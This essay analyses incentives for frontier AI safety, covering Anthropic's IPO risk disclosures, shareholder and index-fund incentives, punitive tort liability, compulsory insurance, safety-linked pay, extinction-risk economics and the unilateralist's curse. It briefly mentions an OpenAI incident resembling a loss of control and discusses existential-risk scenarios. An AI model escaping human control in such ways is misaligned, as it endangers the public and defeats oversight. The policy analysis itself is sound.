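Disclosure might inform investors of some risks that share prices leave out. US securities law requires a company selling shares to the public to describe the main risks of buying them. In September 2026, while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list their shares, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) offered a satirical draft of such a disclosure. The draft gave no guarantee that the company's products "will not precipitate the collapse of civilization", which management considered "an acceptable cost of pursuing its noble mission". It also invited investors to estimate the company's terminal value, a standard term for what a business will be worth beyond the years that analysts forecast, and then withdrew the word "terminal".

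Anthropic published its real prospectus on 26 October. In the central sentence, quoted in full in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company writes that people inside and outside it have raised concerns that advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It does not give a probability in that sentence or say whether it shares the concern. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company is trying to sound as normal as possible.

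The brevity is striking because the whole risk section runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Most of it concerns harm to Anthropic. For instance, the company warns that its models may improve faster than its safety measures, and it lists the consequences as safety incidents, "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", and damage to the business (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The company also admits that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’*.

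In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, the business scholar Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic's IPO prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but omits its risks to everyone else. He wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which could draw on a register of 103 AI risks he has helped build. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic content.

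Anthropic can fairly reply that a prospectus is meant to inform investors, and that the company has been unusually frank with them. Chakravorti's second document would help with the kinds of harm he describes, because regulators and victims could act on what they learned from it. It would do less about extinction, because the public has already read that warning and nobody outside the company gained any new power over what Anthropic builds by reading it.

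Investors read the warning too. On 19 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day of trading, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). The price does not show whether the buyers believed the warning. An investor who believed every word would still have had no reason to buy government bonds instead, because the bonds would be just as worthless after an existential catastrophe.

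### The people in charge would die too

A factory owner can avoid the smoke by living upwind, but executives and shareholders could not escape extinction. They therefore seem to have a very strong reason to prevent it, whatever happens to the share price.

The motive is real, but it accounts for only a small part of the loss. If the company had a million employees and shareholders, they would make up one in 8,000 of the people killed. Even if they all gave full weight to their own survival, they would leave out more than 99.9% of the deaths and all the generations that would never be born.

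Suppose an engineer owns $10 million of the company's shares. The project would raise their value by $1 million but has a 1% chance of killing her. If she values her own life at $10 million, in the sense that government agencies use, the risk costs her $100,000, so she is better off approving the project. She would refuse on selfish grounds only if the risk were above about 9%. On the same assumptions, society should refuse if the risk were above roughly one in 800,000.

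Self-interest restrains small shareholders much more. A retired teacher whose savings include $1,000 of the shares would gain $100 for the same 1% chance of death, and would be foolish to accept. Under these assumptions, anyone with less than about $1 million of shares should oppose the project. But a founder with $10 billion of shares would gain $1 billion, and would have to value her life at nearly $100 billion to turn it down. Real founders may be more cautious, since another billion dollars makes little difference to someone who already has ten. Even so, the people who stand to gain the most tend to have the most influence over the decision.

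Fear for one's own life discourages risk-taking most when the danger is large and close, and when the person taking the risk can remove it. An airline pilot, for example, gains almost nothing by flying dangerously and is very likely to land safely if she is careful. The head of a frontier AI company faces a danger whose size experts dispute, and may believe that rivals would create it anyway. He may also hope that AI will save his life. Anthropic said in its filing that well-managed AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach, and that prospect gives an ageing or sick executive a selfish reason to hurry.

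Semafor mentions an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, warning that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives". Amodei has stayed, though he puts the danger at 10% to 25%. He may think that his company reduces the total risk, so he could stay without being indifferent to it. His staying shows that someone can believe the danger is great, share in it personally and carry on building.

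### Investors who own the whole market

Large index funds own shares in thousands of companies, so they lose money when one company damages the others. James McRitchie argued in court that this creates a legal duty for Meta's directors, and lost. Investors can still act on their own interests without such a duty, and the law professor Jeffrey Gordon has argued that big funds should.

Owning many companies protects an investor against the failure of any one of them, but not against systematic risk, which affects the whole market at once. Gordon's *Systematic Stewardship* (2022) argues that index funds gain little from trying to improve individual companies, about which they have no special knowledge. They can do more for their investors by using their votes and influence to reduce systematic risks. Gordon's examples include climate change and financial crises, but extinction would be the most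 extreme systematic risk.

In the example, suppose a fund owns the same fraction of every listed company, and those companies bear half the damage from a disaster. An investor who owned only the company running the project would approve it however large the harm, but the fund would object once the harm reached about $19 trillion. That limit is well above the $9.9 trillion at which society should object, but it is far better than no limit.

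Extinction should worry the fund even more. The world's listed companies are worth well over $100 trillion, so a 1% chance of losing them all is an expected loss of more than $1 trillion, over ten times the project's expected gain. By this calculation, a diversified owner who takes the danger seriously should vote against the project even without caring about the common good.

Tallarita doubts what he calls "portfolio primacy", the theory that funds will push companies to maximise the value of the whole portfolio instead of each company's own profits. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) tests the theory on climate change and finds several obstacles. Funds can put pressure on listed companies, but many big polluters are private or state-owned. Portfolios hold mostly companies from rich countries, while much of the damage falls on poor countries. A fund manager also runs many funds and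 owes a duty to each, and a policy that helps a broad fund may hurt one that specialises in energy. Directors and executives still answer for the value of a single company, and a low share price exposes them to a takeover.

Most of these obstacles also apply to AI. OpenAI remains unlisted, and Anthropic built its most powerful models before it had any public shareholders. A technology fund would profit from a project that endangered everyone else's investments. Extinction removes one of the difficulties Tallarita raises, because it would destroy every portfolio completely, wherever its companies were based. But it makes another worse, because a fund manager who paid for a campaign to prevent extinction would raise the value of rival funds just as much, and so would win no customers by it.

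Even funds determined to stop a dangerous project might not have the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share, with no right to profits, that gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A trust chooses most of the directors. An index fund that bought Anthropic's shares in November can complain about a dangerous project or sell its shares, but it cannot outvote the co-founders.

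## Whether liability, insurance and pay can make safety profitable

Markets do not reward a company for preventing extinction, but courts, lawmakers and companies themselves can change what earns money. Board Agenda quotes Tallarita as saying that the "best hope for the private governance of AI safety" is to "strike an alliance with the profit motive", though he doubted whether private governance could achieve safety at all. Such an alliance has to make careful companies more profitable than careless ones before a disaster happens.

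### Damages for harm that nobody could collect

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes using lawsuits to make safety profitable. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. When a smaller accident reveals that danger, Weil wants courts to make the company pay punitive damages for it, on top of compensation for the accident itself.

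Suppose a company releases a model that has a one-in-ten chance of causing a $10 million accident. It also has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage and leaves no working courts. The expected harm is $1 million from the accident and $10 million from the disaster. Under ordinary law, the company expects to pay only the $1 million. Under Weil's rule, a court that heard the accident case would award $10 million in compensation and $100 million in punitive damages. The accident has a one-in-ten chance of happening, so the company expects to pay $11 million, the whole expected harm.

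The difference changes what the company will spend on safety. Suppose a $3 million test would halve both risks, saving society $5.5 million on average. Under ordinary damages, the test would save the company only $500,000, so the company would skip it. Under Weil's rule, the test would save the company the full $5.5 million, so the company would run it.

Liability affects a company only if victims can win their cases, and they usually have to prove carelessness. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his own article, points out that US courts do not count deciding not to build a system as a reasonable precaution. He therefore wants strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. This would give a company a reason to drop a project that is too dangerous even when done well. The law already applies strict liability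 to abnormally dangerous activities. *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It.*, also by Weil, gives the examples of someone hit by rubble from a dynamite blast and someone whose neighbour's pet tiger bites off their hand.

For survivable harms, existing law may need less change. In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, Petrin (2026) examines lawsuits over suicides, defamation, car crashes and discrimination, and concludes that courts can generally trace such harm to a company's failures in design, testing, warning or supervision. He expects real gaps to be rare. One arises when unforeseeable harm occurs even though everyone took reasonable care, and strict liability would close it.

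Punitive damages need a bigger legal change. US courts award them only for malicious or reckless conduct. The Constitution also limits how far they can exceed compensation, and in the example they are ten times as large. Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes.

Juries would then have to estimate how likely a catastrophe should have seemed when the company released the system. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil expects rival experts to argue over this estimate. He is not very worried about mistakes, because a company responds to what it expects to pay on average, and errors in both directions roughly cancel out. This seems right for companies that take the possibility of accidents seriously. But an executive who thinks accidents are very unlikely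 will expect to pay almost nothing, however accurate the juries are.

### What the warning accidents have to be like

Weil's scheme fails if nothing goes wrong before the catastrophe. Suppose the smaller accident in the example had a one in 10,000 chance of happening instead of one in ten. To make the company expect to pay the same $10 million for the disaster, a court would have to award $100 billion in punitive damages. At one in ten million, the award would have to be $100 trillion, which no company could pay. Weil concedes that his framework would work poorly if the people running AI companies expect few warnings.

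The size of the danger also matters. In the interview with Filan, he imagines a system that could cause either of two disasters. The probability that it kills a million people is 1 in 10,000, and the probability that it wipes out humanity is one in a million. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first and $80 billion from the second. If a warning accident had a one-in-ten chance, the right award would be ten times the combined harm, or $810 billion, which a company worth $1 trillion could just about pay.

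With a 1% chance of extinction, the expected harm rises to $800 trillion, but an award could take no more than everything the company had. The $1 trillion company described earlier, which expects to gain $99 billion from its project, would still give the project up if it saw roughly a one-in-ten chance of a ruinous award. If it thought a warning accident much less likely than that, it would go ahead.

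The accident must also share its causes with the catastrophe. A $200,000 filter might prevent the $10 million accident but do nothing about the catastrophe. If courts applied the punitive damages mechanically, the filter would save the company $11 million in expected payments while reducing the expected harm by only $1 million. Weil accepts that liability could push companies to "eliminate warning shots, without doing very much to mitigate the catastrophic risk". He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. This would stop the company from profiting unduly from the filter. But if every cheap way of preventing the accident is like the filter, the company would pay nothing for the risk of catastrophe.

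OpenAI's Medicare breach is the kind of accident Weil's proposal depends on, a mostly harmless failure that resembles a loss of control. But it became known only because OpenAI searched its own records. If a court could have awarded enormous damages for it, the company would have had a strong financial reason not to look. A law that punished concealment more heavily than the accident might solve this, if someone could detect the concealment.

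Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung give lawsuits a smaller role, mostly as a "gap-filler" until regulators act. Weil (2024) rejects this view in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. His best argument is that a legislature can make companies pay for risk without knowing how to make AI safe. The companies have most of the expertise, and liability gives them a reason to use it. Weil would keep direct regulation too, as long as it did not displace lawsuits. If warnings are rare, however, regulators have an important advantage because, unlike courts, they can act on a forecast before anyone is hurt.

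### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer can also act before anyone is hurt. Weil would require AI companies to carry more liability insurance as their systems became more dangerous, so a company would have to persuade an insurer to cover a system before training or releasing it. An overconfident executive would then need the agreement of a more cautious decision-maker. Weil was still presenting this requirement as a main part of his framework in February 2026, according to an event notice from Harvard (2026).

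*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that insurers in this position can charge risky customers more, inspect them, make them bear part of each loss, and refuse to cover anyone who does not follow a safety code. Cyber insurers have required customers to adopt multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. Car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. But an insured company has less to lose from being careless, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's supervision outweighs this effect.

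The usual case for compulsory insurance rests on the judgment-proof problem, which is that a company that cannot pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent one. Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance but did not fund his research, estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. He doubts that requiring this would change much at AI firms with such large resources. He expects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave no differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. His doubt has become more plausible since he wrote, because Anthropic raised more than $80 billion by selling shares in November.

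He thinks competition distorts companies' decisions more. For many AI start-ups, the most obvious threat to survival is probably "falling behind competitors and not tail liability risks" (rare but enormous legal claims). Suppose six more months of testing would cut a start-up's chance of a ruinous lawsuit from 0.2% to 0.1%, but raise its chance of running out of money from 10% to 12%. Managers who wanted the company to survive would skip the testing, even if they expected courts to enforce every judgment in full.

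An insurer can help because it does not care which of its customers wins the race, so it can demand the same tests from all of them. These conditions would matter more than the price of the insurance. Trout reports that insurers might charge 6–10% of the maximum payout for a few hundred million dollars of cover. Even at 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which is little for a company that can raise $81.3 billion. The company would find it much harder to ignore a requirement to get the insurer's approval before releasing a model.

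But insurers will not do this on their own. Existing policies usually exclude nuclear and radiological harm, warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout expects that if lawmakers required $100 million of general cover, insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could and the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries. He proposes requiring only the leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from an insurer that none of them owns alone. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to provide that much, so governments would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own jointly. If the developers could not agree, governments could make insurers form a pool.

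This would still leave extinction uninsured, as Trout acknowledges. An insurer that can lose at most $2 billion has no financial reason to treat extinction as worse than a $3 billion disaster. Trout hopes that precautions against the disasters it does cover will also reduce existential risk. Like Weil's proposal, this relies on smaller disasters and existential ones having common causes, but an insurer can require precautions before any accident happens. Trout has also suggested that governments could charge companies premiums for uninsurable risks. For existential risk, he notes, the premium would in effect be a Pigouvian tax, so a public authority would set the amount.

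### What nuclear insurance achieved

Nuclear power shows how well insurance can encourage safety when accidents are rare and very costly. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, so in 1957 the US Price-Anderson Act required them to carry it and promised government help with larger losses. Insurers pooled their money in what became American Nuclear Insurers. The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers dangerous. Its ratings broadly agree with those of the government regulator.

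The insurers also estimated the danger more accurately than a government-commissioned report did. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from their premiums that they expected one serious accident in every 400 years of running a reactor. The report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. Researchers who checked the accident record in 1992 found that the insurers' figure was closer.

Even so, the pool did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Since 1975 the law had also required reactor owners to share the cost of very large accidents anywhere in the country, but they would pay only after an accident, and the rule did not lead them to police one another. They began doing that after Three Mile Island, when they realised that the public would blame them all for the next accident. They set up an institute to inspect plants, and later a mutual insurer that accepts only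 the institute's members. Safety had become profitable for the industry as a whole, but the owners acted on this only after a survivable accident.

AI companies may also have an interest in one another's safety, since a disaster caused by one of them could bring public anger and strict regulation on all. Trout argues that compulsory insurance could make them cooperate before they have an accident like Three Mile Island. Nuclear insurers had an easier task in one respect, because their policies cap what they pay. The maximum cover from the nuclear insurance pool has barely grown since 1957, after adjusting for inflation. These insurers have shown that they can price the share of a nuclear disaster's losses that they agreed to cover.

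Insurers do much worse with dangers they have not thought about. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US insurers commonly included terrorism in business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. The price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. Warnings about AI have at least made insurers aware that a catastrophe is possible, but insurers still have to guess which failure to guard against.

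### Pay and debt that depend on safety

A company can reward its own employees for safety instead of relying on outsiders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers using performance share units, which typically give employees a variable number of shares after three years. The number would rise if the company met its safety goals and fall if accidents happened. Many companies already link executives' pay to goals such as lower carbon emissions.

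An award for avoiding catastrophe would be nearly useless. The engineer in the earlier example stood to gain $1 million from a project with a 1% chance of killing everyone. Suppose the company also promised her $2 million in shares if no disaster occurred. Approving the project would cost her $20,000 of that on average, and she would lose the shares only if she were dead. A reckless team would also collect the full award 99 times out of 100.

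The company would have to reward precautions instead, such as finishing a set of tests before a release, and someone would have to decide which precautions count. The Harvard chapter warns that whoever measures safety will have great influence over pay. It suggests an outside referee, because a board losing interest in safety could set easy targets. This worry is realistic, because research cited in the chapter found that executives nearly always meet the social and environmental goals in their pay plans. Rewarding employees for few reported accidents would be even worse, because they could earn more by not reporting them.

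The chapter also objects that awards paid after three years will not restrain a researcher whose work becomes dangerous decades later, and that employees would dislike waiting much longer for their money. This objection is much weaker if the danger is only a few years away, though the measurement problem remains.

Companies rely on shares partly because young firms cannot afford to pay enough in cash, and employees who own shares have reason to favour profit. The chapter describes two kinds of debt that could raise the cash instead:

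- **Corporate social responsibility bonds**, which the law professor Dorothy Lund has proposed, need not be repaid if the company meets its social goals. A company that sold $1 billion of them could keep the money by staying safe, but would owe it back if it failed.
- **Flexible low-yield paper**, an idea of the law professors Dana Brakman Reiser and Steven Dean, is cheap debt that turns into shares if the company abandons its mission. A company might borrow $1 billion at 1% instead of 6% and save $50 million a year. If it broke its promise, the lenders would take part of the company from its existing owners.

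Both would make shareholders poorer if the company gave up its mission, which is what an alliance with profit requires. They also take effect when the company breaks its promise, rather than after a disaster. But they need people willing to lend on such poor terms, and the chapter doubts that there are enough. OpenAI said that donations and capped profits could not cover the cost of its research. The chapter, published in 2025, also notes that private start-ups had no access to ordinary savers who might care about the mission. That obstacle is now smaller, because Anthropic has been able to reach those savers since it listed its shares. The amounts are still a problem. A $1 billion penalty would be little more than 1% of what Anthropic raised in November, and a larger one would need many more lenders willing to accept those terms.

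### What customers will pay for

Customers already reward some kinds of safety. Trout's example is reducing hallucinations, in which a model presents invented claims as fact. Businesses have been slow to use unreliable models in areas such as core banking, so a company that solved the problem would gain a large advantage. Buyers can compare products using public tests and reviews. When they cannot judge a product themselves, the seller can offer a guarantee. Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe have promised to protect business customers against certain copyright claims, and Munich Re and several start-ups sell insurance for AI products.

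Customers will pay for safety that protects them from harm. Suppose a hospital can choose between two AI suppliers, and the safer one charges $1 million more a year. If the cheaper one's mistakes would cost the hospital $3 million, the hospital will pay the extra. But if the safer supplier's only advantage is a slightly lower chance of ending the world, the hospital gets the same protection when other customers pay for it. Its own purchase would make almost no difference to the danger, so managers with a budget to meet have little reason to pay more.

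Some of what companies learn by making products reliable may also help prevent catastrophes. Trout doubts this will be enough, because preventing rare and uncertain dangers doesn't reliably win a company customers. He cites a survey in which about 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to get more priority. Fewer wanted "much more" when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions. He infers that research on catastrophic risks is the most neglected, though a change in wording is weak evidence for that.

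### Which tail outcomes the tools reach

A tail outcome is unlikely and extreme in size. Liability, insurance and pay differ in how far into the tail they can make safety profitable.

| Tool | Disaster an insurer can cover | Larger disaster, with courts still working | Extinction after related accidents | Extinction without warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability with Weil's punitive damages | Yes | Yes, until awards exceed what the company can pay | Yes, within the same limit | No |
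| Compulsory insurance | Yes | Only through precautions against smaller disasters | Only through such precautions | Only if those precautions happen to help |
| Safety-linked pay and debt | Yes | If the goals include the right precautions | If the goals include the right precautions | If the goals include the right precautions |
| Customer demand | If customers would bear the harm | Weakly | No | No |

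Weil's punitive damages come closest to giving a company a financial reason to care about extinction itself, but they depend on accidents that are frequent enough and closely related to the worst case. If extinction came without warning, only precautions that someone had required or rewarded beforehand could help. An insurer might require them to avoid smaller losses, and a board might make pay or debt terms depend on them to prevent the catastrophe. In either case, someone would have to choose the right precautions without having seen the failure they were meant to prevent.

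## What a sincere commitment to the common good leaves undecided

If neither courts nor markets can make a company careful enough, much depends on the people who run it. Even managers who own no shares and want only what is best for humanity would have to decide whether to build a technology that might make everyone richer and healthier but might also kill everyone. They could want the best outcome and still not know how large the danger is or how much danger the benefits are worth.

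### How much danger the benefits are worth

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, treats the choice as a trade-off between economic growth and extinction. In his simplest model, each year of running an advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a fraction *g* and has a probability *δ* of killing everyone. A planner who wants to maximise humanity's total welfare should keep the AI running as long as

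*δ × v ≤ g*

Here *v* is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. For the average American, Jones puts the value of a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, the expected loss is 6% and the planner keeps the AI running. At a 2% risk, the loss is 12% and the planner shuts it down at once. Jones made up both risks for illustration, but nobody today could tell a 1% risk from a 2% one.

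As people get richer, another dollar means less to them and a year of life is worth more dollars. So *v* rises, and the planner eventually stops. The stopping point depends on how fast extra money loses its value, and economists routinely use both of the following assumptions. If a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, a planner facing a 1% yearly risk of extinction runs the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the total chance of extinction has reached one in three. If a dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich, the planner facing the same yearly risk stops after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a total risk of 4%.

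A company deciding whether to launch a powerful system is closer to Jones's second model, in which the whole risk comes at once. If humanity survives, growth rises permanently from 2% to 10% a year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction the planner would accept, with and without medical advances that raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Value of an extra dollar to someone twice as rich | Faster growth only | Faster growth and doubled lifespans |
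|---|---|---|
| About half | 35% | 57% |
| A quarter | 4.9% | 29% |
| An eighth | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because extra years of life keep their value in the model, while extra money soon loses its value. In Jones's simple illustration, the number of births each year is fixed and everyone is equally happy, so doubling lifespans doubles total welfare. A planner who cared only about that total would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction for that doubling.

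Two equally benevolent managers can agree that a project has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still make opposite decisions because they disagree about the future of medicine. Both accept the middle row of the table. One expects AI to bring growth but no great advance in medicine, so the highest risk she would accept is 4.9%, and she cancels the project. The other expects AI to double lifespans, so he would accept a risk of up to 29%, and he goes ahead.

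Caring more about future generations would not make them agree. Jones also considers an AI that makes people infinitely rich at once. Under the middle row's assumption, the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 7.1%. A planner who gives the distant future more weight accepts only 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more of what she values. But if the AI would also double lifespans, the same extra weight raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. I would not rely on the 91% figure, which comes from a model where fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever.

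Even so, his simpler illustration avoids that assumption and still gives 50%.

Jones does not offer these models as an answer, and they leave out a good deal. They treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than that should set lower limits on risk. The models also leave out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that a benevolent planner would often prefer not to develop AI that can do all human work if nobody can reduce the risk to zero. The exception is when there is no ceiling on how good a richer life can be, which is roughly the assumption in the table's top row.

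Managers who go ahead must decide how much to spend on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at the usual $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth more to each person than a year's economic output per head. In his main example, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%, and spending could remove half of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national output on safety every year, or about $13,400 per American. Counting the welfare of one future generation as large as the present one raises the figure to 29.5%.

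Yet when Jones ran the model ten million times with varied assumptions, leaving out future generations, the best amount to spend on safety was zero in a third of the runs. In those runs, the danger was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In his main example, the best amount falls to zero if safety spending is one-fifth as effective as he assumes. So two managers who agree about values and about the danger can still disagree about whether to spend heavily on safety research or spend nothing, because one of them doubts that it works.

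### How large the danger is

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, a range that contains every limit in Jones's table. A manager could therefore cite researchers' estimates to support launching or cancelling almost any project.

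The survey used four versions of the question, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out in defence of the median. Three produced a median of 5% and the other 10%. That is decent evidence that the wording did not create the result, but much weaker evidence that the researchers know the answer, since people can be consistent about something they have no good way to estimate.

The answers also depend on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the median answer was about 50%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, though the wording also differed and AI had advanced in the meantime.

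Some of the best-known estimates measure different things. In the interview quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Dario Amodei gave a 10% to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". He included misuse by people and governments, and conflict that AI might provoke. His figure often appears in lists of extinction estimates, but many such catastrophes would leave survivors, so his estimate for extinction alone could be much lower.

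A manager looking for a neutral opinion might ask an AI system. Kauk put the survey's question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the similar answers probably come from what people have written, including published polls. Asking several models would make a manager more confident without adding much independent evidence.

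### Disagreement inside the companies

People who work at frontier AI companies see systems that outsiders cannot, but they still disagree. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

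Hubinger stayed at Anthropic. He and Coxon may disagree, but both seem to think the danger is real. Coxon did not accuse the company of bad faith. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he did not think Anthropic was cutting corners at the time. He feared that competition would eventually push even a careful company into greater risks.

By November the argument also covered what the companies should do next. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. People also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson answered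 that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

The sources were anonymous and Mills does not say how many held each view, so the report cannot show which is more common. It does show that "put safety first" is compatible with at least three policies: fixing the models and releasing them, keeping them inside the company, or no longer making them.

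The companies have also reached different judgments. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Within days, Anthropic said that its own most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of their usual roles. But the two companies were judging different models, so both may have been right.

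### Why the most optimistic company decides

A single company can launch a dangerous system, so the companies' judgments do not average out, and their disagreement does more harm than it would if they did. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when any member of a group can act alone, the group will act too often, even if every member cares only about the common good. They named this the unilateralist's curse.

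Suppose five altruistic companies are each considering the same launch, and its true value to humanity is −1 on some scale. Each company's estimate equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A company launches if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than +1 and has a 16% chance of happening. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42%. So there is a 58% chance that at least one company launches, even though each has an 84% chance of making the right decision.

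The physicist Joseph Rotblat was once in a similar position, and his motives were good throughout. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

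Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. The companies could share their information and act on their best joint estimate. If they cannot talk, each could require a margin of safety before launching. A sensible bidder at an auction similarly offers less than her own estimate, because winning suggests that she has overestimated. The companies could also keep their separate opinions and let a vote or a single member decide for all. The table applies these rules to the five companies and to a good launch with a true value of +1.

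| Rule | Chance the bad launch happens | Chance the good launch happens |
|---|---|---|
| Each company follows its own estimate | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Each launches only if its estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One company decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All act on the average estimate | 1% | 99% |

If the companies' errors are independent, as these figures assume, voting and pooling prevent nearly all the bad launches and give up very few good ones. But real companies read the same research, hire from one another and use similar tests, so they are likely to share some errors. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance of a bad launch would be 16% under any rule that acts on a positive estimate, and voting would not reduce it.

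There are also practical obstacles. Sharing information may be dangerous if it helps others build the system, and people often still disagree after hearing all the same facts. A vote binds only those who agree to obey it. Scientists have held back together at least once, though by consensus rather than a vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines.

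Giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem. If any of five well-meaning directors could block the good launch, the chance that at least one would do so is also 58%. A company that keeps adding safety vetoes will therefore lose some projects that would have benefited humanity.

### Whether the curse is really a curse

The obvious objection is that people who defied their peers have done a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them presumably opposed it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. The essay argues that society already punishes dissent heavily, so a general rule of conformity would slow progress further.

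Bostrom and colleagues concede that such a rule might not have improved history. But they say people may remember the successes better than the failures, and the curse could still be real if it offset too much deference in the past. As an example of a failure, they cite Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) better explains when to worry about the curse. Society often benefits from overconfident people because other institutions catch their mistakes. A chemist who is too hopeful about a new malaria drug should still pass it on, since years of trials will reveal its side effects. The curse matters most where such protection is missing, as Armstrong expects it to be with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technology. He says future AI involves all three.

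This seems to me the right distinction.

Semmelweis's critics could test handwashing and abandon it if it failed. A mistaken launch can also be survivable, but nobody could reverse one that caused an existential catastrophe.

### Who ends up in charge

So far, the companies have been assumed to be as likely to err toward pessimism as toward optimism. In reality, people who think a technology is too dangerous tend not to found companies to build it, so the companies that exist are not a random sample of views about its danger. Bostrom and colleagues raise this as a problem for voting, because people who abstain early never acquire the ability to act and so get no vote.

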